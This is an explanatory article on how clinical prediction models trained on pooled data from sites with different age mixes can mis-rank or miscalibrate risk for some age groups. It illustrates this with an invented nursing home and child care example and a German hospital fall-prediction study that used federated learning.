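# Age-skewed predictions from clinical models trained on pooled data from sites with unequal patient mixes

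## Pooled clinical data and how an age skew is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, test results or an X-ray image, into a probability. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for such models, separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. FRAX, which estimates fracture risk, is a well-known example. Doctors use these probabilities to decide who needs more tests, closer monitoring or treatment.

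Developers build a model from the records of past patients with known outcomes. These records often come from several sites (hospitals, nursing homes, child care centres or other places that contribute data), and a model trained on all of them together is called a pooled model. When the sites serve patients of very different ages, the pooled model may make systematically worse or shifted predictions for some age groups. This fault is called an age skew.

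Training is a search for the settings, or parameters, that keep the model's errors small on the records at hand. Developers first pick a loss, a number for how wrong a single prediction was. For yes-or-no outcomes they often use the log loss, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, list among the standard measures. If the model puts a patient's risk at *p*, the loss is −ln *p* when the patient had the outcome and −ln(1 − *p*) when the patient did not. A patient who had the outcome costs 0.22 if the model put the risk at 80%, and 2.30 if it put the risk at 10%. Training then looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all *n* records:

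$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is what the record holds about patient *i* and $y_i$ is 1 or 0 for the outcome. Minimising the average in this way often serves small subgroups badly, as Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, point out. The reason is easy to see if one splits the average by group, with $n_g$ records and an average loss of $L_g$ in group *g*:

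$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}L_g$$

Each group contributes to the average training loss in proportion to its number of records. Suppose 95% of the records come from older patients and 5% from younger ones, and a parameter change lowers the older patients' average loss by 0.01 but raises the younger patients' by 0.15. The overall average still falls by 0.0095 − 0.0075 = 0.002, so minimizing it favors the change.

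This trade-off only arises when the model has to compromise. A resting heart rate of 130 is normal in an infant but worrying in an 80-year-old, and a model without age as an input must treat the two readings alike. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. An ideal model should predict better when it knows a patient's group if the same findings carry different risks in different groups, and gains nothing from knowing the group otherwise. With age as an input, enough flexibility and enough records of each age, a pooled model could in principle fit everyone, but real datasets often have too few records of some ages.

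### Why developers pool sites, and what comes with the records

Researchers pool clinical data mainly to get more patients. A model trained on one small site tends to overfit, meaning that it picks up chance patterns in that site's records and then predicts poorly for new patients. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds that larger combined datasets let researchers study more complicated relations between predictors and outcome, and test a model directly across many populations. Pooling is especially useful for rare outcomes, since a single site may see only a handful. A longer companion paper under the same title cites a review of covid-19 prediction models in which 79% of the published validation studies had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome.

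A larger dataset does more to reduce overfitting than to resolve differences between sites. De Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021) observe in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* that a model can still do poorly after developers have dealt with overfitting, because the link between a predictor and the outcome may change from one setting to another. Sites also differ in patient mix (the make-up of their patients by age, illness and severity) and in base rate (the share of a group that has the outcome). If 80 of a ward's 1,000 patients fall during their stay, the ward's base rate of falls is 8%.

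Patient records can be imbalanced in two ways that are easy to confuse. Subgroup imbalance means that one group of patients supplies far more records than another, such as 9,500 records from people over 65 and 500 from people under 30. Class imbalance means that far fewer patients have the outcome than don't, as when 2 patients in 100 have the disease. Either can occur alone, but real data tend to have both. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital dataset in which 13.5% of patients died and 76% were between 50 and 90 years old. In such data, the scarcest records are those of young patients with the outcome. A dataset of 10,000 records with 500 young patients and a 2% base rate would have about ten.

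Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, show where each imbalance enters. They split what a model sees into core features, which reflect the disease itself, and attributes *a*, such as age, and rewrite the predicted probability as a product:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{core}\mid y)}{P(x_{core})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{core})}{P(a\mid x_{core})}\cdot P(y)$$

Class imbalance affects the last factor and shifts predictions towards the more common label. Subgroup imbalance affects the middle factor and lowers the model's confidence for patients with the rarer attribute. If age has no connection with the outcome beyond what the core features already capture, the middle factor equals 1 and age drops out of the product.

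### Ranking, risk level and errors

The most widely reported measure of a prediction model is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it:

$$AUROC=P(R_1>R_0)$$

$R_1$ and $R_0$ are the predicted risks of the two patients, and a tie counts as half. For example, if two patients with the outcome have predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and three without it have 20%, 5% and 5%, the model orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

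The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and reached an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would appear safe.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. A calibrated model satisfies

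$$P(Y=1\mid R=r)=r$$

for every predicted risk *r*, so that of 200 patients at a predicted 10%, about 20 should have the outcome. If only 8 do, the model overestimates their risk two and a half times. A quick summary is the ratio of observed to expected cases, where "expected" is the sum of the predicted risks. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23 in those 894 women, so there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Analysts also report a calibration intercept, whose target is 0 and which falls below that when risks are too high on average, and a calibration slope, whose target is 1 and which falls below that when the predictions are too extreme at both ends.

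A model can rank patients within a group perfectly and still get the group's risk level badly wrong. Suppose one of ten young patients has the outcome, and the model gives that patient a risk of 40% and the other nine 20% each. The AUROC among the ten is 1, but the predicted risks add up to 2.2 cases, more than twice the one that occurred. A pooled model that has carried over the base rate of older patients would overestimate young patients' risk in this way.

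Predicting risk at the wrong level starts to matter when somebody acts on the prediction. A threshold is the predicted risk at or above which the model flags a patient for some intervention, and choosing it is a medical judgement. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless major operations for each one that a cancer patient needs. At that threshold in the validation, the model flagged 414 women with cancer (true positives, TP) and missed 20 (false negatives, FN). It also flagged 164 women without cancer (false positives, FP) and did not flag the other 296 (true negatives, TN).

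The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model does not flag:

$$FNR=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}=\frac{20}{434}=4.6\%$$

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged patients who do not have the outcome:

$$FDR=\frac{FP}{FP+TP}=\frac{164}{578}=28.4\%$$

Many papers report sensitivity (recall), which is 1 − FNR, and precision (positive predictive value), which is 1 − FDR. The false positive rate has a different denominator, the number of patients without the outcome, and here it is 164/460, or 36%.

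The false discovery rate depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a model misses 20% of patients with the outcome and wrongly flags 10% of those without it, at every age. A third of its flags are false where the base rate is 20%, and 86% are false where it is 2%. When treatment depends on a risk threshold, calibration errors can also change who is treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British heart-risk tools with almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated tool would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

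### What an age skew can mean

A model with an age skew may rank patients less accurately in some age groups, predict risks that are too high or too low for those groups, or have different error rates across age groups at a shared threshold. It may have any one of these problems without the others, so it matters which one a study measured.

Worse ranking means that within some age group the model does less well at placing patients with the outcome above patients without it. The natural check is an AUROC for each age group, but one should not set those figures against the overall AUROC. The overall figure mixes pairs of patients of the same age with pairs of different ages. Writing *a* and *b* for age groups, one can split it as

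$$AUROC=\sum_a\sum_b P(a\mid Y=1)\,P(b\mid Y=0)\,P(R_1^a>R_0^b)$$

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) works out decompositions of this kind. Where age itself predicts the outcome, pairs of patients of different ages are easy to rank. In *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs*, an analysis of high blood pressure in Chile, the AUROC was 0.89 overall and between 0.74 and 0.76 within each of three age bands. The drop comes from removing the variation in age and does not mean that the model fails in every band. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) describes a limitation of comparing one age band with another, which is that the comparison misses whether the model ranks ill patients in one group below healthy patients in another. That matters if a hospital works down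 a single list.

A wrong risk level means that predictions for an age group are higher or lower than the group's actual risk. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* gives a mild example from CRISK, a heart-risk model that allows for patients dying of something else first. Among women, CRISK predicted somewhat too little risk for the younger ones and modestly too much for the older ones. Opposite errors can partly cancel in a check of the whole population, so calibration has to be checked separately for each age group, which takes many patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, and the dataset imagined earlier has only ten young patients with the outcome.

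A model has unequal errors at a shared threshold when it misses more patients, or raises more false alarms, at some ages than at others. The differences can be large even where the model ranks patients equally well at each age. Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, tested models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. One model had an AUROC of 0.95 at ages 18 to 29 and 0.94 at ages 70 to 89, but it missed 77% of the correct codes in the younger group and 45% in the older. Of the codes it assigned, 65% were wrong in the younger group and 25% in the older. The younger group supplied 7% of the data and the older 29%, though some of the gap in errors may come from young patients having fewer diagnoses to find.

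A difference in average predicted risk between age groups is not in itself bias, because true risk differs with age. A model that gave 25-year-olds and 85-year-olds the same average risk of hip fracture would be wrong about at least one group. Even a model that predicts every patient's risk correctly can have unequal error rates across age groups. For example, if 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients each have a true risk of either 30% or 5%, and a model predicts those risks exactly and flags patients above a 15% threshold, its false positive rate will be higher in whichever group has more patients at 30%.

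| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 30% risk (flagged) | 500 | 100 |
| Patients at 5% risk (not flagged) | 500 | 900 |
| Average predicted risk | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Patients with the outcome | 175 | 75 |
| False negative rate | 14% | 60% |
| False discovery rate | 70% | 70% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it misses 60% of the younger patients with the outcome and ranks patients less well within the younger group. This happens only because most young patients with the outcome come from the large pool at 5% risk. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues prove the general case, that the best possible model for every group is calibrated in each but usually has unequal error rates. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness. The missed patients still matter, and a clinic might want a lower threshold or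 better predictors for younger patients, but more training on the same inputs would not help.

Calibration within each age group is therefore the better first check, but the result applies only to patients like those in the records. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when selection has shaped the data, comparisons between groups can be invalid without explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. If only the sickest children reach the hospitals that contribute records, a model can be well calibrated for those children and still overstate the risk for children in general.

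## A worked example of nursing home and child care records in one model

Suppose a health authority trains one model on records from nursing homes and child care centres to predict who will need to go to hospital. In this invented example, nursing homes supply 9,000 of the 10,000 records and child care centres supply the other 1,000. Each record holds one predictor, whether the person had a fever, and one outcome, whether a hospital admitted them.

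| Invented records | Number | Admitted | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home, fever | 1,800 | 900 | 50% |
| Nursing home, no fever | 7,200 | 900 | 12.5% |
| Child care, fever | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Child care, no fever | 600 | 6 | 1% |

The base rate of admission is 20% in the nursing homes and 2.2% in child care. Fever quadruples the risk at both sites, so it is a useful sign in both.

### A model that sees only fever

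A model whose only input is fever can make just two predictions, one for everybody with a fever and one for everybody without. The log loss is lowest when each prediction equals the share of those people who went to hospital:

$$\frac{900+16}{1800+400}=41.6\%\qquad\qquad\frac{900+6}{7200+600}=11.6\%$$

A feverish child therefore gets a predicted risk of 41.6%, about ten times the true risk of 4%. A child without fever gets 11.6% instead of 1%. The predictions for residents are only a little low, at 41.6% instead of 50% with fever and 11.6% instead of 12.5% without, because residents supply most of the records behind both fractions.

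A calibration check on the whole pool would find no problem, because the predicted risks add up to 1,822 admissions, exactly the number that occurred. But the model predicts 236 admissions among the children, who had 22, and 1,586 among the residents, who had 1,800. The excess of 214 among the children offsets the shortfall of 214 among the residents.

At a threshold of 20%, the model flags everybody with a fever. Of the 400 flagged children, 384 did not go to hospital, a false discovery rate of 96%, compared with 50% for the nursing home residents. But the model misses a smaller share of the children who went to hospital (6 of 22, or 27%) than of the residents who did (900 of 1,800, or 50%), so an auditor who looked only at missed cases would conclude that the model works better for children. The model ranks patients about equally well in both settings, with an AUROC of 0.67 within child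 care and 0.69 within the nursing homes.

The harm from false alarms depends on what a flag leads to. A clinic that sets a 20% threshold accepts up to four needless interventions for each one that a patient needs, but among the children it would get 24 for each needed one. A perfectly calibrated model with a 3% threshold would flag the same 400 children, which might be reasonable if a flag only meant a phone call to the parents. But the clinic chose 20% and is unknowingly using something like 3% for children.

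### Counting both sites equally

An obvious remedy is reweighting, which makes some records count more in training. If each child care record counts *w* times, the prediction for people with a fever becomes

$$\hat p_{fever}(w)=\frac{900+16w}{1800+400w}$$

With *w* = 9, both sites have the same total weight. The prediction for people with fever falls to 1,044/5,400, or 19.3%, and the prediction for people without fever falls to 954/12,600, or 7.6%. Feverish children still get a prediction nearly five times their true risk, while feverish residents get 19.3% even though half of them will go to hospital. Since 19.3% is below the threshold, the model flags no one, so it raises no false alarms but misses all 1,800 residents who need admission.

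A small change in the weight can also change the result abruptly. At *w* = 8 the model predicts 20.6% for fever and flags 2,200 people, but at *w* = 9 it flags nobody. Lowering the prediction for feverish children to 8%, twice their true risk, would take a weight of about 47, and feverish residents would then get 8% as well. Because the formula does not distinguish the two groups, it always gives them the same number, between 4% and 50%, and reweighting only moves error from one group to the other.

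The reweighted model's prediction is correct for a different population, one that is half children and half residents. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard version of the method, importance weighting, which multiplies each group's loss by its share of a target population divided by its share of the training records. For this target the weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, a ratio of nine. In such a population 19.3% of feverish people would go to hospital, as the model predicts, but nobody treats that population as one group of patients.

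### Adding age

In the example everybody in child care is a child and everybody in a nursing home is old, so telling the model a person's age group also tells it the site. Logistic regression, the most common method for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up effects on the scale of log odds, where the odds are the risk *p* divided by 1 − *p*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\cdot\text{child}+c\cdot\text{fever}$$

Here "child" and "fever" are 1 or 0. The formula expresses the effect of fever as an odds ratio, the odds with fever divided by the odds without. This ratio is 1 ÷ (1/7) = 7 for residents and 0.0417 ÷ 0.0101 = 4.1 for children. The formula allows only one fever effect for both groups. The fitted odds ratio is 6.95, close to the residents' value, because residents had 1,800 admissions and children had 22.

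This makes the predictions for children slightly less accurate. The coefficient *b* lowers the predicted risk of all children together until their predicted admissions add up to 22, the correct total. The predictions are still spread too widely, at 4.5% instead of 4% for feverish children and 0.7% instead of 1% for the others. Adding a single input removed nearly all of the tenfold error.

An age-by-fever term, *d* · child · fever, lets the model fit a separate fever effect for children. The model then has four coefficients for four kinds of record, so it reproduces every rate exactly.

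| Predicted risk | True risk | Fever only | Fever only, sites weighted equally | Fever and age | Fever, age and age-by-fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, fever | 50% | 41.6% | 19.3% | 49.9% | 50% |
| Resident, no fever | 12.5% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Child, fever | 4% | 41.6% | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4% |
| Child, no fever | 1% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 0.7% | 1% |

The perfect last column overstates the model's accuracy, because "true risk" here means the rate in the training records. The children's odds ratio is based on 22 admissions, 6 of them without fever. Three fewer admissions among the children without fever would raise it to 8.3, and three more would lower it to 2.7. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.6, which includes the residents' odds ratio of 7.

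Whether the extra term is needed depends on the scale. Fever multiplies the *risk* by exactly four at both sites, so a regression that multiplies risks instead of odds would fit all four rates with one effect for fever and one for age. Developers rarely know beforehand on which scale, if any, a predictor has the same effect in two age groups.

Sometimes no change of scale helps. Do, Nandi and colleagues (2021), in *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations*, give body weight in covid-19 as an example. Being overweight raises the risk of death particularly in adults under 65, while in older people a higher body mass index often goes with better nutrition and helps them survive a serious infection. One shared coefficient has to compromise between effects that may point in opposite directions. Their remedy gives each group *k* its own coefficients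 $\beta_k$ and fits all groups together by minimising

$$-\sum_k\frac{1}{n_k}\,\ell(\beta_k)+\lambda\sum_{j<k}\lVert\beta_j-\beta_k\rVert_1+\dots$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which is the total log loss with its sign reversed. Dividing by $n_k$ makes every group count equally, the same ninefold weighting as above, but now it does not drag the residents' predictions down, because the residents have coefficients of their own. The λ term charges for differences between groups. With λ at zero the groups get separate fits, and as λ grows the coefficients merge into a single set. A moderate value would draw the children's uncertain 4.1 towards the residents' 7.

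The dots stand for two more penalties. One keeps the number of predictors small, and the other pushes the groups towards similar false positive and false negative rates. The second would make predictions less accurate in the invented example. Admitted residents have much higher true log odds than admitted children, so the model could reduce this penalty only by overstating the children's risks or understating the residents'.

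Adding age as an input brings the model's predicted risks close to the true ones, but no child's predicted risk reaches the 20% threshold. The false negative rate among children is therefore 100%, and the threshold suits only the nursing homes.

### How two sites inflate one AUROC

If each site instead supplies 9,000 records at the same admission rates as before, child care has 198 admissions. A model that ignores fever and assigns everyone the base rate of their site, 20% for the nursing home or 2.2% for child care, has an AUROC of 0.5 within each site because everyone there gets the same prediction.

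In the pooled records, 49.6% of the pairs that make up the AUROC match an admitted resident with a child who was not admitted, and the model ranks all of these correctly. Another 46.0% match two people from the same site, who have the same predicted risk, so each pair counts as half. The remaining 4.5% match an admitted child with a resident who was not admitted, and the model ranks all of these incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore 0.496 + 0.460/2 = 0.73.

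The gain in AUROC from pooling depends on the mix of patients. With the original 9,000 nursing home and 1,000 child care records, the same model scores only 0.55, because few of the people who stayed out of hospital are children. Adding sites with low-risk patients can therefore raise a model's published AUROC without changing its predictions at any site. Rolf and colleagues note that AUROC, unlike ordinary loss, is not a weighted average of the values for each group, so the overall AUROC can lie outside the range of the site AUROCs.

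A good model also scores higher on the equal mix than within either group. The model with fever, age and their combination scores 0.81 on the mix, but only 0.69 among residents and 0.67 among children. The 0.81 is a fair description for a regional service that ranks everybody on one list, but a nurse at a child care centre compares only children and should expect 0.67.

### Noise, bias, variance and the size of a group

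The example has several kinds of error in it, and they call for different remedies. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's expected error in each group *a* into three parts:

$$\bar\gamma_a=\bar N_a+\bar B_a+\bar V_a$$

Noise *N* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Bias *B* is the error that arises when the model's typical prediction, averaged over many possible training sets, differs from the best possible prediction. Variance *V* is the error that arises because predictions change from one training set to the next. The difference in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part.

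Variance contributes negligibly to the squared error of the model that uses only fever, because each prediction is based on thousands of records.

| Squared error, fever-only model | Children | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0213 | 0.1375 |
| Bias | 0.0634 | 0.0015 |
| Total | 0.0847 | 0.1390 |

The total error is lower for the children than for the residents, even though the model gets the children's risks wrong by a factor of ten. Almost none of the children go to hospital, so their outcomes are easy to predict, and their low total error hides a bias more than forty times that of the residents. Adding age as an input removes the children's bias but widens the gap in total error between the groups from 0.054 to 0.116, so anyone who judged the model by that gap would reject the improvement. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when noise differs between groups, no model can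 equalise their errors without new inputs or extra bias or variance.

Their remedy for a large difference in bias is a more flexible model. For a difference in variance it is more records from the small group, and for a difference in noise it is new measurements, such as a child's breathing rate. Reducing bias can increase variance. For children, the age-by-fever term removes a squared bias of about 0.000016 but adds about 0.000012 of variance, so with 1,000 child records it barely reduces the error. With half as many records, the model without the term would do slightly better.

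Chen and colleagues used real data to estimate how much of a gap in error rates more records would close. They predicted which adults earned over $50,000 from US census records, and the difference between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000. Curves fitted to the results suggested that a gap of 0.04 would remain with unlimited data. Their clinical experiment used notes on 25,879 adults in intensive care and compared ethnic groups, not ages. White patients made up 70.8% of the records but did not have the lowest error in predicted deaths, so group size evidently explains only part of the differences in error. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%.

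Chen and colleagues' curves let a group's error depend on its own records alone. Rolf and colleagues add the total, since in a pooled model one group can learn from another's records. They model the error of group *g* as

$$r_g\approx\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g$$

The first term shrinks as the group's own records $n_g$ accumulate and the second as the whole pool $n$ grows, while $\delta_g$ does not shrink with either. If each group has its own separate model, $\tau_g$ is zero. If group membership has no bearing on the outcome and the model reflects this, $\sigma_g$ is zero and records from any group are equally useful. Most pooled models lie in between. For a linear model where the groups share slopes but differ in their starting level, Rolf and colleagues show that a group's excess error has one part of order $1/n_g$ for the level and another that shrinks with $n$ for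 the slopes. In the invented example, the model has to estimate the children's level of risk from 1,000 records, but it can use all 10,000 to estimate a shared fever effect.

One of their experiments splits patients by age. They trained models to recognise malignant skin lesions in photographs, varied the share of patients aged 55 or over while keeping the training set the same size, and measured error as 1 − AUROC. In the fitted curves, the error for older patients depended only on the number of older patients, and doubling that number would cut it by about 13%. The error for younger patients fell with more photographs from either age group. They warn against relying on the exact parameters, which vary considerably between fits. The asymmetry still matters for pooling, because adding records from younger people would have done little for the older ones.

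The same formula can be used to choose the training mix. If the groups are equally hard to learn and the first term falls as $1/n_g$, error over the whole population is lowest when each group's share of the training set is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. If 10% of the population are children, the best training set is 25% children. If the first term falls more slowly, as $n_g^{-0.2}$ (the rate fitted for the older skin patients), the best share is about 14%. In both cases, some over-representation of the small group improves even average accuracy.

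Weighting the existing child records is a poor substitute for collecting more. Counting each record nine times gives 22 admissions the weight of 198 but adds no new children, and large weights make the fit depend heavily on a few people. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, weighting helped most when a group was nearly absent from the training set, but it helped less than a better mix of training data did. They also found that predictions for the smallest groups could get worse when the model received group membership as an input, probably because it had so few records from which to learn each group's own effects.

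In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on a general sample and trained them further on sets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lungs, the model was as accurate on older patients after further training without any of them as after further training on them alone. But on skin images, the model was almost 10% less accurate on one source of images if further training included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the first round of training nor the model's initial performance on it predicted whether the group would be sensitive to its share of the further training data. A better predictor was how far apart the groups were in the model's internal representation of the images. When the model represents two groups similarly, records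 from one can be used to train it for the other.

That result is not a reason to be confident about pooling nursing home and child care records. Fluid around the lungs means much the same on an X-ray at 45 and at 75, but a fever means something different in a toddler than in a frail 85-year-old. The models had also trained on both age groups before the experiment began, and a developer starting with a pool that is 90% nursing home records can't count on that.

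### What real records look like

There appears to be no published model that predicts individual patients' outcomes from pooled nursing home and child care records. The closest research is on norovirus, a stomach virus that spreads easily in both places. *Norovirus genotype distribution in outbreaks of acute gastroenteritis*, an eight-year study from Yokohama, compared virus types in outbreaks among children and older people but includes no prediction model. According to CDC's *Common Settings of Norovirus Outbreaks*, over half of reported norovirus outbreaks in the United States occur in long-term care facilities. A model trained on all reported outbreaks would therefore be weighted towards nursing homes, as the invented model is.

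The records are hard to combine. The University of Michigan's *Expert Q&A* on its child care surveillance programme describes how workers at 25 centres log each child who goes home ill or stays away sick, with the symptoms and whether the child needed medical care. Healthy children aren't logged, which is one way that 40% of a centre's records could show a fever. Nursing home models often use facility-level data instead. Dolezel, Wang and Gobert (2025), in *Predicting High Urinary Tract Infection Rates in Skilled Nursing Facilities*, used 94,877 records, each describing one facility in one year by features such as its beds and nurse staffing. These can't go into the same table as records of individual children.

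Even where the records match, the outcome may not mean the same thing at both sites. In *A study on group fairness in healthcare outcomes for nursing home residents*, Inouzhe, Barrio and colleagues (2023) examined past decisions in Spain's Basque Country and did not build a tool to predict new ones. They compared 8,032 nursing home residents with 77,779 other people aged 60 or over, all with confirmed covid-19 infections between March 2020 and January 2022. For each of four periods, they estimated how much living in a nursing home changed the chance of hospital admission, death and death in hospital, adjusting for age, other illnesses, prescriptions and timing. They used eight methods so that the results would not depend on a single one.

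The seven methods that made these adjustments estimated that, in the first wave, residents were 31 to 48 percentage points less likely to be admitted than comparable people living elsewhere and 8 to 19 points more likely to die. By the Omicron wave, the evidence of a difference was weak. Inouzhe and colleagues had no direct measure of frailty, which could explain part of the gap. However, an unmeasured factor would need roughly as much influence as age and all recorded illnesses combined to overturn their findings for 2021. Some residents received hospital-style care at home or in specially equipped nursing homes, which would have lowered their admissions without leaving them untreated.

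A hospital admission label records who got a bed, and in spring 2020 that depended on where people lived as well as how ill they were. About 42% of the nursing home residents' records came from that first wave, compared with 7.5% of other people's. A pooled model with nursing home status as an input would learn from these data that residents with covid-19 seldom go to hospital, and would predict a low risk of admission for them in a later year when they could go.

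## Fall prediction at a university hospital and a geriatric hospital

In *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care*, Nanevski, Jäger and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which patients would fall, using records from a university hospital and a geriatric hospital in Germany. The university hospital supplied 931,726 patients with a mean age of 58, of whom 1.12% fell. The geriatric hospital supplied 12,773 patients with a mean age of 79, of whom 13.53% fell. The geriatric hospital therefore had 1.4% of all the patients but 14% of those who fell.

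Age explains little of the gap in base rates between the two hospitals, although older patients fell more often at both.

| Age | University hospital: patients | Fell | Geriatric hospital: patients | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 | 135,627 | 1.2% | 1,281 | 11.3% |
| 70–80 | 118,549 | 2.0% | 4,560 | 12.1% |
| 80–90 | 100,742 | 3.0% | 5,851 | 14.6% |
| 90–100 | 40,067 | 3.6% | 1,069 | 16.6% |

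If the geriatric hospital's patients had fallen at the university hospital's rate for their age, about 2.5% would have fallen, but the actual rate was more than five times that. The geriatric hospital's patients may be frailer or stay longer, which gives them more time to fall, or its nurses may record falls more thoroughly. Whatever the reason, an 85-year-old had a very different recorded risk at the two hospitals. A model given a patient's age but not the hospital has the same problem as the fever-only model in the nursing home example.

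The university hospital also had more older patients than its mean age suggests. About 43% of its patients were 60 or over, and it had 31 times as many older people as the geriatric hospital had in total.

### Merging the records and training the models

The hospitals measured frailty differently. Nurses at the university hospital used the Jones index, which rates how independently a patient manages tasks such as eating, washing and walking. The geriatric hospital used several specialised tests, including the Tinetti test of balance and gait and the Mini-Mental State Examination, which tests memory and thinking. Nanevski and colleagues built a common table of 124 columns. They used a single column for any fact that both hospitals recorded in different places, such as whether a patient wore an orthosis. They also kept columns for facts that only one hospital recorded, leaving them blank for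 the other hospital's patients.

Such a blank column reveals which hospital a patient came from. It also limits how much one hospital's data can improve predictions for the other, because a rule based on the Tinetti score can't distinguish between university patients who lack one. The team checked that the common table gave the same results as each hospital's original columns when they trained on one hospital alone, but this check does not cover a model trained on both.

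The team used XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 75, and raises or lowers the predicted risk of each resulting group. XGBoost adds trees in rounds, and each round corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The team did not resample the data by dropping patients who did not fall or by duplicating or synthesising patients who did, so the models were trained and tested at the actual fall rates. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four.

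They then compared three ways of training. Each "separate" model used only one hospital's records, which is the only option for hospitals that do not cooperate.

For the "retrained" models, the team took the finished model from each hospital and continued training it at the other, using that hospital's records. Only the model moves between hospitals, so the records can stay where they are.

The federated model trained on both hospitals' records at the same time. In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to every site, each site improves it using its own records, and the server combines the improvements into a new shared model for the next round. The team simulated this on one computer, with two programs acting as the hospitals and a third as the server.

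### Accuracy after combining the hospitals

The table gives each approach's median AUROC across the five folds. It includes two sets of rules that the team tested for comparison, a German nursing standard and an international guideline for preventing falls. The last row, calculated from the published patient counts, shows the AUROC from ranking patients by ten-year age band alone.

| AUROC | University hospital | Geriatric hospital |
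|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.926 | 0.735 |
| Retrained | 0.924 | 0.735 |
| Federated | 0.841 | 0.737 |
| German nursing standard | 0.703 | 0.556 |
| International guideline | 0.565 | 0.606 |
| Age band alone | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The model's higher score at the university hospital (0.926, against 0.735 at the geriatric hospital) does not show that it works better there. University patients ranged in age from 19 to over 100, so using age alone raises the score most of the way from chance to a respectable level. Nearly everyone at the geriatric hospital was old, so age helped little there. Ranking university patients by age also worked better than either set of rules, which makes those rules a weak baseline at that hospital.

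Another reason to be cautious about 0.926 is that Nanevski and colleagues do not say whether they kept only the procedures and secondary diagnoses recorded before a fall. These were among the most influential inputs at both hospitals. If the data include a head scan ordered because of a fall, the model is partly detecting falls that have already happened.

Training on both hospitals' data improved predictions at neither. Retraining barely changed performance. Federated learning did not change performance at the geriatric hospital and lowered it by 0.085 at the university hospital, about half of that hospital's own model's lead over the age bands. Nanevski and colleagues say both methods make models "unlearn" what they had learned about a hospital, but their figures support this only for the federated model.

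Predictions suffered at the larger site, the opposite of the effect expected from simple majority bias. If every record counted equally, the university hospital would have 73 times the influence of the geriatric hospital, so predictions for the geriatric patients should have suffered instead.

### Why the larger hospital may have lost

A likely explanation is that the federated method did not count every record equally. The team used Flower, an open-source tool for federated learning, which can combine XGBoost models in two ways. In one, the sites take turns. In the other, called bagging, every site adds the same number of trees in each round and the server appends them all to the shared model, according to Flower's *Federated XGBoost with Bagging Aggregation* (2023). Flower's source code for bagging does not adjust for how many records each tree was trained on. With bagging, the geriatric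 hospital would have supplied half of the trees from 1.4% of the patients.

Nanevski and colleagues do not name their method. They write that the model trained "simultaneously" on both hospitals' data, which fits bagging better than the hospitals taking turns. The rest of this explanation is an inference.

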